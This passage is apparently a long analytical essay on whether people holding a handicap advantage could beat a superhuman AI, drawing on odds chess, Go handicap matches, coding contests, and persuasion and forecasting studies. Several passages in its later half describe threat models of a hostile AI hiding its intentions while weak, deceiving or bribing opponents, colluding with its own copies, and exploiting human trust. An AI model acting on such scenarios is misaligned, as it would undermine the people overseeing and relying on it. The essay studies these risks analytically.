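The second move is better whenever people miss the reply more than a quarter of the time.

The Leela odds programs are built to play moves of the second kind. They are versions of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine based on the ideas behind AlphaZero, and their developers trained them to play with pieces missing. A commenter on *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, an analysis of their online games, says they trained against Maia, a set of neural networks that imitate human players. *Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)*, a Lichess article, shows Leela retreating a knight to a worse square to avoid a swap, since swaps help the side with more pieces, and heading for strange pawn structures that few people have ever played. People often fail to punish these moves, though an opponent as strong as Leela probably would.

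The same commenter says that, until recently, the program played worse when it searched more than about 1,000 lines of play. It would find replies that refuted its most promising moves and reject those moves, even though a human opponent might well have missed the replies.

The Leela programs therefore predict how people will behave and act on the prediction, which most language models failed to do in the beauty contest. Stockfish beat Leela Chess Zero in a 2025 match between engines, according to The Spectator, so the Leela programs' success doesn't come from being the best at ordinary chess.

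### A rook down in Jerusalem

On 29 November 2025, 19 people played the Leela odds programs for prize money at a chess club in Jerusalem. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem*, a report from the developers' side, covers 38 games, and Leela started 31 of them without a rook. The human players had 90 minutes each, plus 30 seconds a move. Leela played at blitz speed on two home computers, one of which ran up to 12 games at once. Its opponents in the rook-odds games were rated from 1900 to 2463, with an average of 2166.

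Leela won 18 of the 31 games, drew 8 and lost 5. That is 71% of the points, which corresponds to a rating of 2321 for Leela without its rook.

Leela won most of its games by keeping the position so complicated that its opponents eventually overlooked something or ran short of time, rather than through their obvious blunders. Lichess gives each player an accuracy score by comparing their moves with Stockfish's choices. Nobody won a rook game with a score below 97%, and some players lost with scores of 90% to 92%. The five people who won simplified the game into endings they knew how to win, much as titotal had done.

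The report estimates that a person needs a rating of about 2400 to break even in a slow game with an extra rook. That is the level of an International Master, the title below grandmaster. With an extra knight, the figure is about 2600, the level of a strong grandmaster. The rook estimate is reasonably well supported, although many of the players were young and probably stronger than their ratings. The knight estimate is much less certain, because Leela played only two knight games in Jerusalem, winning both, one against the highest-rated player there.

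Thinking time also matters a great deal. The report includes 59 online games at rook odds against grandmasters from the world's top 50, most of them with three minutes a side plus two seconds a move. Leela won 39, drew 11 and lost 9, which corresponds to a rating of 2909. This is almost 600 points higher than in Jerusalem, although Leela played fast in both cases. The difference is presumably mostly due to people playing worse when they have to hurry.

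The Spectator reports that Hikaru Nakamura, then the world number two, had an extra knight in every game of an online blitz series against LeelaKnightOdds and still lost 14–2. By the rating formula, that score implies a gap of about 340 points. Grandmasters used to do much better with this handicap. One scored 80% against Komodo, an older engine, according to a report titotal found.

### What online games can't measure

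By December 2025 the Leela odds programs had played more than a million games online, but these games are less informative than the 31 in Jerusalem because people chose when to play and when to stop. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* suggests several ways in which this makes Leela look stronger than it is:

- People who start winning regularly tend to stop or switch to a smaller handicap, while people who keep losing often carry on.
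- Leela moves quickly, and people tend to copy its speed.
- The games are unrated and a rematch is always available, so people may resign too early.

One person played more than a thousand games, enough to distort the results for a whole rating group. The analyst guesses that estimates of Leela's strength from these games are a couple of hundred points too high. The Jerusalem event avoided most of these problems because the organisers set the handicaps in advance and paid for good results.

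Even after a generous correction, titotal's results don't carry over to the new programs. According to the Jerusalem report, a person needs to be close to International Master strength to break even with an extra queen in blitz. titotal, rated about 1100, won nine games out of ten with the same advantage against Stockfish. The clock may explain some of this difference, since titotal doesn't mention a time limit. But a gap of more than a thousand points is hard to explain unless the new programs also play better against people. The gap also shows that the earlier estimate of about 1500 for AlphaZero without its queen was far off.

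Humans can still beat Leela with larger handicaps. One commenter on the online analysis, who had played perhaps 15 ordinary games in their life, beat Leela within about ten games when it played without its bishops and knights. Another, with a blitz rating of about 2470, played some 70 games at queen odds and worked out how to score more than half the points.

A handicap is also worth more to a better player. The grandmaster Larry Kaufman, whom titotal quotes, estimates that an extra knight is worth about 1,000 rating points to an International Master, 600 to a player rated 1800 and perhaps 50 to an average eight-year-old. The child will probably lose a piece by accident before the extra knight has any effect.

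### Two stones in Go

In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, took a two-stone head start against KataGo in Seoul and won two of their three games.

The broadcasters' computer estimates put Shin's starting advantage at about 18.5 points and his chance of winning at 99%. Shin had put his own chance at about 10%, according to Chosun Online's *AIに勝った「人間の囲碁」…囲碁世界1位の申真諝九段、1敗の後に2連勝で逆転* (2026). The two estimates of his chance differ so much because the computer's is presumably based on both sides playing like a strong program. Shin had to hold the lead himself, and he had never beaten a program this strong in practice, even with two stones.

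Shin also had more time. *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that he had five hours a game, then 30 seconds a move in overtime, while KataGo had at most 20 seconds a move. KataGo also had to stop calculating while Shin was thinking, according to *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (Yangcheng Evening News, 2026). His result therefore reflects both the two-stone handicap and the favourable time rules.

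In the first game, Shin's estimated chance of winning was briefly above 99%, but he made a mistake in the lower-right corner and resigned after 245 moves. He changed his approach for the second. International Business Times' *Go World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Shocks AI KataGo With 4.5-Point Win* reports that he chose a long standard sequence that settled about a quarter of the board within the first 53 moves. This left KataGo less room to create complications, and Shin won by 4.5 points. In the third game he concentrated on securing territory and won by 11.5 points.

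Yangcheng Evening News explains why strong players avoid fighting superhuman Go programs. When KataGo starts a fight or leaves a weak group of stones undefended, a human opponent assumes that it has found an answer. This is an example of Vingean uncertainty, and it can make a person back away from fights they would have won.

The Korea Times (2026) reports that Shin still couldn't say with confidence that he would beat KataGo consistently with two stones. Three games are too few to tell. His estimate of a 10% chance in each game was probably too low, because at that rate he would win at least two out of three less than 3% of the time. But a player with only a 30% chance in each game would do so about 22% of the time.

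KataGo may also have made the task easier by playing the way Stockfish does. Shin remarked that KataGo doesn't take desperate risks even when it is behind. A Go program trained to exploit human mistakes, as the Leela odds programs are, might need to give more than two stones for a fair game.

People have also become better at using a head start. The commentator Park Jung-sang told The Korea Times that even three stones would have been hard for a human if professionals hadn't spent the past ten years training with AI.

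### How amateurs beat Go programs on even terms

Before the match, Shin said it was currently impossible to beat AI in an even game, but people had already done it using the trick an adversarial program discovered.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), by Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues, describes a program that won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at settings where KataGo was superhuman. Its most effective attack is to let KataGo build a ring of stones around a small group and then surround the ring from outside. KataGo doesn't detect the danger until it is too late to save the ring. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the research team, learned the method and won 14 of 15 games without a computer's help during play.

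The developers of KataGo responded by adding positions of this kind to its training. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tom Tseng and colleagues tested that defence and two others: training a program repeatedly against new attackers, and using a different type of neural network. Some of the defences stopped known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three. Most of the successful new attacks were variations on the ring.

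These results show that fixing a flaw in a superhuman program can leave similar ones open, even when its developers know what to look for. They are from 2024, so they don't show whether the KataGo that Shin faced still had the weakness. He didn't rely on it in either of his wins.

Knowing about such a flaw can help a human player more than several extra stones. But it took a computer to find this one, and the attacking program could practise against KataGo as much as it needed. A person who met an unfamiliar opponent only once could not practise this way.

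### A close contest that lasted one year

The AtCoder World Tour Finals, an annual programming competition in Tokyo, show how quickly a close contest can become one-sided. In the heuristic division, programmers look for the best answer they can find to an open-ended problem too large to solve perfectly in the time available. In the other, the algorithm division, they write programs that solve mathematical problems exactly.

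In the 2025 heuristic final, the Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak, known as Psyho, beat a system from OpenAI with a score about 9.5% higher, according to Government Technology's *Can humans prevail against AI in coding competitions?* (2025). After ten hours of work, he described himself as "barely alive". OpenAI's system came second, ahead of the other 11 finalists.

Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026) reports that the organisers chose a problem for the 2026 heuristic final that they expected to suit humans. The contest ran over two days, and the rules in AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic* (2026) allowed no submissions between 10 p.m. and 8 a.m. Contestants had to arrange mirrors, beam splitters and light-absorbing blocks on a 20-by-20 grid to produce 100 different levels of brightness, with at most 200 changes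 to the parts. A human led briefly on the second day. But OpenAI's system finished close to the maximum of 50 billion points, with about seven times the best human's score, according to the Korean data journalist 안 in *이젠 AI 가성비 전쟁?*.

A score seven times as high doesn't mean seven times the skill, because scores depend on how the organisers award points. The extra time people would need to match the system's result is a more useful measure. Psyho told Understanding AI that it would be at least a few days, though he stressed that this was hard to predict. A fair handicap in a two-day contest might therefore be several extra days.

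OpenAI's system won the algorithm division too. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026) reports that it scored 8,300 points and the best human scored 4,300. The system solved all five problems, including two that no human finalist solved, although the last one took it almost six hours and several wrong attempts. Understanding AI notes that OpenAI's models weren't good enough to enter this division a year earlier.

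Another team's system had a similar result at the International Olympiad in Informatics, a contest for school students. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ginsburg, 2026) reports that the system scored 535.4 out of 600 on the 2026 problems, under the same limits on time, internet access and submissions as the contestants. The best human scored 498.27.

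Competitors in these contests had equal time limits but not equal resources. OpenAI's system included software for using more computing power during the competition. Sakana AI's system beat 804 people in an ordinary AtCoder heuristic contest and, according to the company, used $1,300 of computing. titotal's argument treats resources as a way for people to offset an AI's intelligence, but an AI with money can buy more computing time to improve its performance.

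### From board games to real conflict

titotal's basic claim is right. Even a near-beginner can beat a superhuman chess program with enough extra pieces, so greater intelligence doesn't guarantee victory from every starting position. Miles's comparison can't show that the details of a conflict are irrelevant, because in chess the starting position is one of those details.

The chess results don't show how large an advantage people would need against a superhuman AI. In titotal's games, going from an extra rook to an extra queen raised the win rate from about 2% to 90%, so a modest error in judging the handicap could change the likely winner. An advantage that is more than enough against Stockfish is far too small against Leela. Both programs are superhuman at ordinary chess, and their ratings there would not have revealed this difference.

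Real conflict differs from chess in ways that titotal partly acknowledges, and most of them seem to favour the more intelligent side. Chess players, for example, can see every piece and know that a game has begun. In titotal's most hopeful case, people discover a hostile AI early, while it still depends on them for electricity and computers, and the world's armies unite against it. A reader objected that spotting deception is itself a contest of intelligence, and that a capable AI wouldn't reveal itself while it was weak. This is a serious problem for titotal's argument, because the AI could partly choose its own handicap by choosing when to act. But secrecy can also work against the AI. It may not know who is monitoring it or what they have noticed, and reasoning can't fully replace that information.

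Chess pieces also can't change sides, but an AI could bribe or deceive some of the people opposing it. It could steal their money or invent something that makes their weapons less useful. The human side might not act together, whereas a chess player controls every piece. But people can add to their resources during a conflict. titotal suggests they might use a less intelligent AI they can control to help defeat a more intelligent one.

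Speed matters more outside chess. Chess players take turns, so a faster thinker never gets two moves in a row, but in a real conflict an AI might take many actions before people had understood the first. The results at rook odds suggest how much hurrying can hurt people's play, even when they get the same number of moves. But thinking faster doesn't make a factory quicker to build, and titotal notes that it is hard to outthink a missile on its way to a server farm. Another reader replied that the AI might be the one launching the missile.

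Both sides can also get more direct practice for a board game than for a war between people and AI. titotal needed about 50 games to win one with an extra rook, and Shin studied KataGo for months and still lost the first game. Humanity might have only one chance against a generally superhuman AI. The AI would have little direct practice either. The Leela programs became good at exploiting human mistakes by playing chess against imitations of people, and nothing comparable exists for such a war. An AI could still learn a great deal from the written record of human behaviour, but that is less direct preparation.

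Luck plays a larger part in war than in chess, and it tends to help whichever side would otherwise lose. It would improve people's chances against an AI with a sound plan and enough resources, but it would also give a badly outnumbered AI some chance of winning.

The lesson that probably carries over best is to use an advantage to reduce a stronger opponent's options, rather than try to out-think it in a complicated position. titotal swapped pieces, the winners in Jerusalem headed for simple endings, and Shin settled part of the board early. In a conflict with an AI, the equivalent might be to disconnect networks or shut down the computers it runs on. But people who shut down their own networks would lose services they depend on, whereas a chess player who is ahead can swap knights without being worse off.

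## Forecasting, persuasion and conflict outside fixed games

People would need a smaller advantage over a hostile AI if its extra intelligence gained it little. How much it gains depends on how far it is possible to exceed the best human performance.

Katja Grace sorts tasks by their headroom, or room to improve on human performance, in AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), a critique of the argument that advanced AI will probably destroy humanity. Some tasks have little headroom because people already do them almost perfectly, like solving a Rubik's cube. Others have little because people already get most of the value, as in designing forks, which Grace suggests are 95% as good as they can be. Headroom is much greater where people use clumsy methods, as in mental arithmetic, or where the result depends on how fast someone can think.

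Contests are harder to classify because their headroom depends on whether it is measured by performance or by wins. A sprinter who is 1% faster than every rival finishes the 100 metres only a tenth of a second ahead, but wins nearly every race. If both sides improve equally, though, neither gains an advantage. Grace gives the example of superb AI prosecutors facing equally superb AI defence lawyers. She guesses that the tasks that matter have plenty of headroom, but calls it an open question.

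### How far ahead anyone can see

Long-range weather forecasting has little headroom because the atmosphere is *chaotic*, meaning that small errors keep growing. Suppose the error in a forecast doubles every two days. An initial error of size e then grows, after t days, to

e × 2^(t/2).

Suppose the error in a forecast doubles every two days, and the forecast becomes useless when the error reaches some fixed size. If better instruments cut the initial error to a thousandth, it takes about ten doublings (2¹⁰ is 1,024), or 20 days, to grow back to its original size. The forecast therefore stays useful for about 20 more days, and another thousandfold improvement in measurement adds only about 20 more.

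The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that in real weather, errors in small features, such as single clouds, double much faster than errors in large ones, so each reduction in error extends the forecast by less than the one before. If the first halving of the error added two days, and every later halving added 80% as much as the last, the total could never exceed ten days. In practice, weather forecasts become random about 15 days ahead, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026).

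Chaos limits how far ahead a planner can predict, but not how well it can react. A sailor who can't predict next week's gusts can still win a race by reading the next few seconds of wind better than the other crew. Similarly, an AI that revised its plans every hour could do very well with only a few days' foresight.

### Tools against long-term plans

Two computer scientists, Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over* (2022), use the limits on foresight to argue that people could hold their own. They accept that AI will far surpass people in many fields, and even that someone may build an AI that makes plans lasting years. Their argument runs as follows:

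- The AI's opponents will be people with AI tools, not people on their own.
- AI tools with only short-term goals can be extremely powerful at work such as designing a bridge or writing a program to a specification, and people can judge this work when they see it.
- The further ahead a strategy looks, the less superior reasoning improves it, because chaos and the reactions of many other people make distant results unpredictable.
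- An AI that plans years ahead would therefore have no overwhelming advantage over human leaders with good tools.

Barak and Edelman imagine two competing firms, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers, the other run entirely by AI. The AI executive might follow strategies that nobody can explain, like a queen sacrifice in chess that can be justified only by working through a vast number of variations. They think the real world is too unpredictable for such strategies to be worth much.

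Barak and Edelman also doubt that AI systems will pick up long-term goals by accident. Training that rewards a programming system separately for each task does not reinforce doing one task badly to make later ones easier. Long plans are also hard to learn by trial and error. If each step has a 5% chance of leading to a dead end, a learner completes a 10-step plan about 60% of the time but a 200-step plan less than once in 28,000 attempts. This point is now partly out of date, since OpenAI's system beat every human in a two-day programming contest in 2026, though two days is far shorter than the decade-long plans they had in mind.

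One argument that long-range decisions depend less on intelligence uses Swedish army entrance tests. Men who became chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees had scored 0.85 standard deviations above average, while doctors had scored 1.2 above. The executives earned three times as much. But executives' scores also rose with company size, from 0.4 standard deviations above average in the smallest group. Large companies may attract better applicants, or reasoning ability may matter more as decisions get bigger. Either way, we can infer little from differences between people about a system well outside the human range.

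The argument depends most on the third premise. Even if the tools match the AI at every short-term task, people still have to decide which tasks to set and what to do with the results. If the AI does this better too, an all-AI team beats one led by a human, an objection that a reader raised to a similar argument of Grace's. Barak and Edelman therefore need long-range judgement to leave little room to improve on human performance. They give reasons to expect this but do not prove it.

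Grace's version relies less on chaos. She argues that people are powerful mainly because they share knowledge and work together. A Stone Age genius might struggle all day to fetch a pot of water, while an average American today can order drinks from across the ocean. Even with von Neumann's help, the Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years. We should therefore not expect an AI somewhat cleverer than any one person to outdo a whole society.

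She also compares an AI with built-in abilities to a person who has the same abilities as tools. Someone who multiplies quickly in their head has an advantage when comparing prices in a supermarket, but for one large financial decision, a person without that skill can use a calculator. By this reasoning, people with tools should do worst in rapid exchanges and best in large, slow tasks.

Defenders of the case for concern reply that a slightly superhuman AI is the wrong one to consider. They argue that developers will keep building more capable systems, partly because competition makes goals harder to reach. For example, winning an election is more difficult when the other party also has an AI strategist. Eventually, they say, some system will be able to overpower humanity, and it will need headroom in only a few tasks to do so. They are right that headroom in a few tasks would be enough,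 so a list of tasks without headroom can't be reassuring by itself.

But the reply is weaker if it assumes that everyone else's capabilities stay the same. A modern soldier with a machine gun could defeat a large band of ancient warriors, yet no single soldier can conquer a country today, because other people have modern weapons too. A very capable AI might likewise face people helped by other capable AI systems. The comparison fails if the AI systems side with one another, which may be easier for copies of the same program than for soldiers.

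### Testing the argument on persuasion

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor drew testable predictions from the headroom argument. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that AI will far outperform people, as it does in chess, in relatively few real-world mental tasks. In many others, they argue, people are already close to the limit because most of the remaining error comes from chance and is "irreducible". They predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at two such tasks, forecasting geopolitical events such as elections and persuading people to act against their own interests, especially if the people work in teams and have simple automated tools.

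*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test of expert persuaders so far. In three of its four experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. The researchers didn't tell them which kind of partner they had. A comparison group chatted with an AI about a nonpolitical topic.

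The human persuaders had strong incentives, with a top prize of £1,000. The debaters, who included four world champions, also chose the topics and had about eight hours of paid preparation.

| Human persuaders | Shift towards the proposal, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
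| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Forty-three debaters each had two four-hour coaching sessions with the AI that had beaten them. They could see how much each of their earlier conversations had changed the other person's view, and what the AI would have written instead. They improved by about one point, which could easily be due to chance.

The AI seems to have won by writing more. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters, and its checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across groups, persuaders who made more such claims changed more minds, and false claims worked about as well as true ones.

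Speed evidently matters in text conversations about policy. This is awkward for Narayanan and Kapoor, who accept that people are slow but say it doesn't matter in most areas. The debaters may well have been close to the best that someone typing at human speed can do, but the AI wasn't limited to that speed.

The fourth experiment used money, because people can change an answer on a scale without giving anything up. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. The canvassers increased the average gift by 6.6p and the AI increased it by 21.3p.

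These donors probably didn't act against their own interests. They gave up money they had only just received, for a cause that many people support without persuasion. Narayanan and Kapoor had already made this objection to an earlier test, in which AI models tried to talk people out of a £20 bonus. A donor who cares about children may regard the £1 as well spent. In a better test, the AI would try to persuade people to do something they had already said they didn't want to do, though a high-stakes version would be hard to justify.

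The prediction about self-interest therefore remains open, but the reason behind it looks weaker. An AI had three times the effect of professional fundraisers on the same task, so the fundraisers were not near the limit of what persuasion can achieve.

The effects also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed participants again five to ten months later, the AI's average effect on attitudes had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. When the donors received another £1, neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on how much they gave. Someone who faces a persuasive AI can use this by postponing irreversible decisions, though it isn't clear how long they would have to wait, since nobody measured the effects after a day or a week.

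### Testing it on forecasting

The *Brier score*, a standard measure of forecasting accuracy, makes the idea of irreducible error exact. It is the square of the difference between the forecast probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If the best available information supports a probability p and a forecaster says f, then

average score = p(1 − p) + (f − p)².

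Skill can remove only the second part of the average score, which is the squared gap between the forecast and the true probability p. If p is 70% and the forecaster says 80%, the average score is 0.21 + 0.01 = 0.22. A perfect forecaster would say 70% and still average 0.21, which is only 0.01 better.

But p depends on what the forecaster has read. If a little-known document raises the probability to 90%, the irreducible part falls from 0.21 to 0.09. Some error that seems irreducible is therefore due only to not having time to read everything. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, describes how the company's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic and monitored Vatican newsletters for the Pope's travel plans. The writer says a language model can do research in half an hour that would take him a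 week.

Human forecasters were still ahead of AI until recently. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that a team of professionals on the forecasting platform Metaculus outscored a team of the best bots in four successive quarters from mid-2024 to mid-2025. Metaculus (2026) projected in February that AI would overtake its professionals by mid-2027. Superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, also beat the best model in an earlier round of ForecastBench, another comparison. Their Brier score was 0.081 and the model's was 0.101, where lower is better (Forecasting Research Institute, *How well can large language models predict the future?*).

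In July 2026, Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the gap had probably closed. The leading system, from Cassi AI, was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters, which means only that the data couldn't rule out equal accuracy. It also ranked above them on questions from prediction markets and similar platforms, which often require judgement about one-off events. Three months earlier, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* had reported that the best AI's error on these questions was about 50% higher than the superforecasters'.

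Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a commercial interest in the answer, but its objections are reasonable. Its *Not So Fast* points out that the comparison sets new AI systems against predictions the superforecasters made in 2024. The two sides answered different questions, so the institute has to adjust for difficulty. *The copier line*, an analysis of the scoring, notes that only 57 of the superforecasters' resolved questions came from markets, yet together these count as much as the 521 questions generated from data series.

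A superforecaster quoted in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* says that if enough systems enter, one will pass by chance. If 20 independent systems each had a 5% chance of passing by luck, there would be a 64% chance that at least one did. The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges that its comparison becomes less reliable over time and plans a new round with superforecasters this autumn.

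The Metaculus Cup avoids the problem of old forecasts, because people and AI systems answer the same questions at the same time. On 5 September 2026 an AI won one of these seasonal contests for the first time. AI systems also came second and fifth, and people third and fourth. Hindustan Times reports that the winning bot's developer, Jeffrey Liang, spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. The scoring rewards forecasts that are close to the truth for longest, which favours anyone who can update many forecasts every day. The human entrants may not have been the best in the world.

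*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, describes their predictions about forecasting and persuasion as already false or soon to be. That is premature for forecasting. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, and the best evidence so far shows rough equality with superforecasters, on questions that cover much more than geopolitics. Their theory would predict equality if people were already near the limit of forecasting accuracy. If AI scores on geopolitical questions keep improving well beyond the superforecasters', that would count against the theory, while a plateau would be consistent with it.

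Neither comparison provides much evidence about strategy over several years. The cup covers only four months. Choosing a policy also requires *conditional forecasts*, which estimate what would happen if someone took a particular action. Experts consulted for Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* thought AI was still worse than top superforecasters at these, though nobody had recent measurements. A human chief executive of the kind Barak and Edelman imagine would need conditional forecasts most of all.

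### What the person adds

The longest record of people working with AI tools comes from advanced chess, where players call such teams centaurs. In 2005 two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, used three computers to win an online tournament against a field that included grandmasters with their own engines. They were good at deciding which computer to consult and which positions to examine more deeply.

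According to Barak and Edelman, human–engine teams consistently beat engines alone in that period, but no major tournament of this kind seems to have been held since AlphaZero appeared. They presume that the human would now be unnecessary. In correspondence chess, which allows engines, nearly all games between top players end in draws. A person with an engine can therefore be very hard to beat, but the engine alone could probably draw most of those games.

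A person improves on a tool only by knowing when to overrule it. Suppose a tool is right in 90 cases out of 100, and its user disagrees with it in 20. In those 20, the tool is right 12 times, the user 6 times and neither of them twice. A user who always insists on their own answer lowers the total to 84. But if the user has special knowledge of five of those 20 cases, and is right in four of them while the tool is right in one, overruling the tool only in those five raises the total to 93.

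*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the person and the AI working alone. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. In another, on identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. The combination tended to help when people alone were better than the AI, perhaps because they could then tell when to trust it.

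A trial with 50 American doctors, published by Ethan Goh and colleagues in 2024, had a similar result. Doctors who could use GPT-4 scored 76% on difficult diagnostic cases, and doctors without it scored 74%. GPT-4 alone scored about 16 points higher than the doctors without it. These experiments used older AI models, and people would presumably have fewer good reasons to overrule better ones.

Forecasters can combine their judgements by averaging them, so nobody has to overrule anyone else. Suppose a person's and an AI's errors are independent and neither tends to forecast too high or too low. If the person's average squared error is four times the AI's, the best weighted average gives the person's forecast a weight of 20% and has a squared error a fifth lower than the AI's alone. If the person's squared error is a hundred times the AI's, the best weight is about 1%, and averaging reduces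 the squared error by about 1%. A much weaker forecaster can still help a little, but only by forming an opinion before seeing the AI's. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI company Mantic, told Hindustan Times that he treats its system like another professional forecaster.

People can also contribute information, even if they don't reason better than the AI. AI forecasters still fail to read some web pages, according to Telling the Future, and a person can visit a factory or ask a colleague what happened at a meeting.

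### Who is competing

If a player beat the world champion by copying every move from Stockfish, few people would say that the player had outplayed the champion, because anyone else who copied the moves would have done just as well. The child who follows the rules of noughts and crosses didn't invent them either, but can remember them, check why they work and use them without help.

Outside games, who sets the goal and keeps the proceeds often matters more than who supplies the skill. A shipowner who can't navigate can choose the port, leave all the skilled work to an AI navigator, and still compete in the shipping business, though not in navigation. This holds only as long as the owner can notice that the ship is heading somewhere else and replace the navigator.

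It is rational to follow advice you can't improve on if the adviser is working for you, but an adviser with its own aims can exploit that trust. Barak and Edelman hope that people can check AI advice without being able to produce it, much as students can learn quantum mechanics that took physicists generations to discover. Persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues give some reason for doubt, because the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no relation to how strongly participants felt that their partner had lied. Those participants were strangers in a short chat, with little time to check anything. A leader with days to decide and a second AI to check the first would be better able to judge the advice, unless both systems made the same mistakes or had the same aims.

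### When a small edge is enough

Even if AI can become only slightly better than people at judgement, that may be enough to out-compete them. A reader of Grace's article objected that an AI only slightly better than people at business could out-compete most of them almost at once. Suppose an AI wins 52% of evenly matched contests against people. It has about a 62% chance of being ahead after 100 contests and is practically certain to be ahead after 10,000.

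The gains grow faster if the winner can reinvest them. A bettor who stakes 10% of their money on each of 1,000 even-money bets and wins 550 ends up with about 150 times the original sum. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. This was the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history, so luck probably contributed, and bettors who lost everything with similar methods don't make the news. The AI company FutureSearch gained a more ordinary 6% since June on an initial $100,000.

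An edge of this kind doesn't last, because a bettor with millions of dollars moves the prices in a small market and other people's AI systems soon find the same mispriced bets. Copies of an AI can take part in many contests at once, but they share its weaknesses. If one copy misjudges a situation, the other 9,999 probably do too, so an opponent who discovers the mistake can use it against all of them.

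The weaker side should also prefer a few large contests to many small ones. A side with a 48% chance of winning each contest is almost as likely as its opponent to win a single one, but over many contests it will very probably lose more than it wins. Its other option is to stop competing. Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026) reports that Veniamin Veselovsky, a co-founder of Preseen, expects AI systems to dominate prediction markets soon. Small investors can respond by not betting. Withdrawing from a labour market or an election is much harder, and a country under attack can't stay out of the war.
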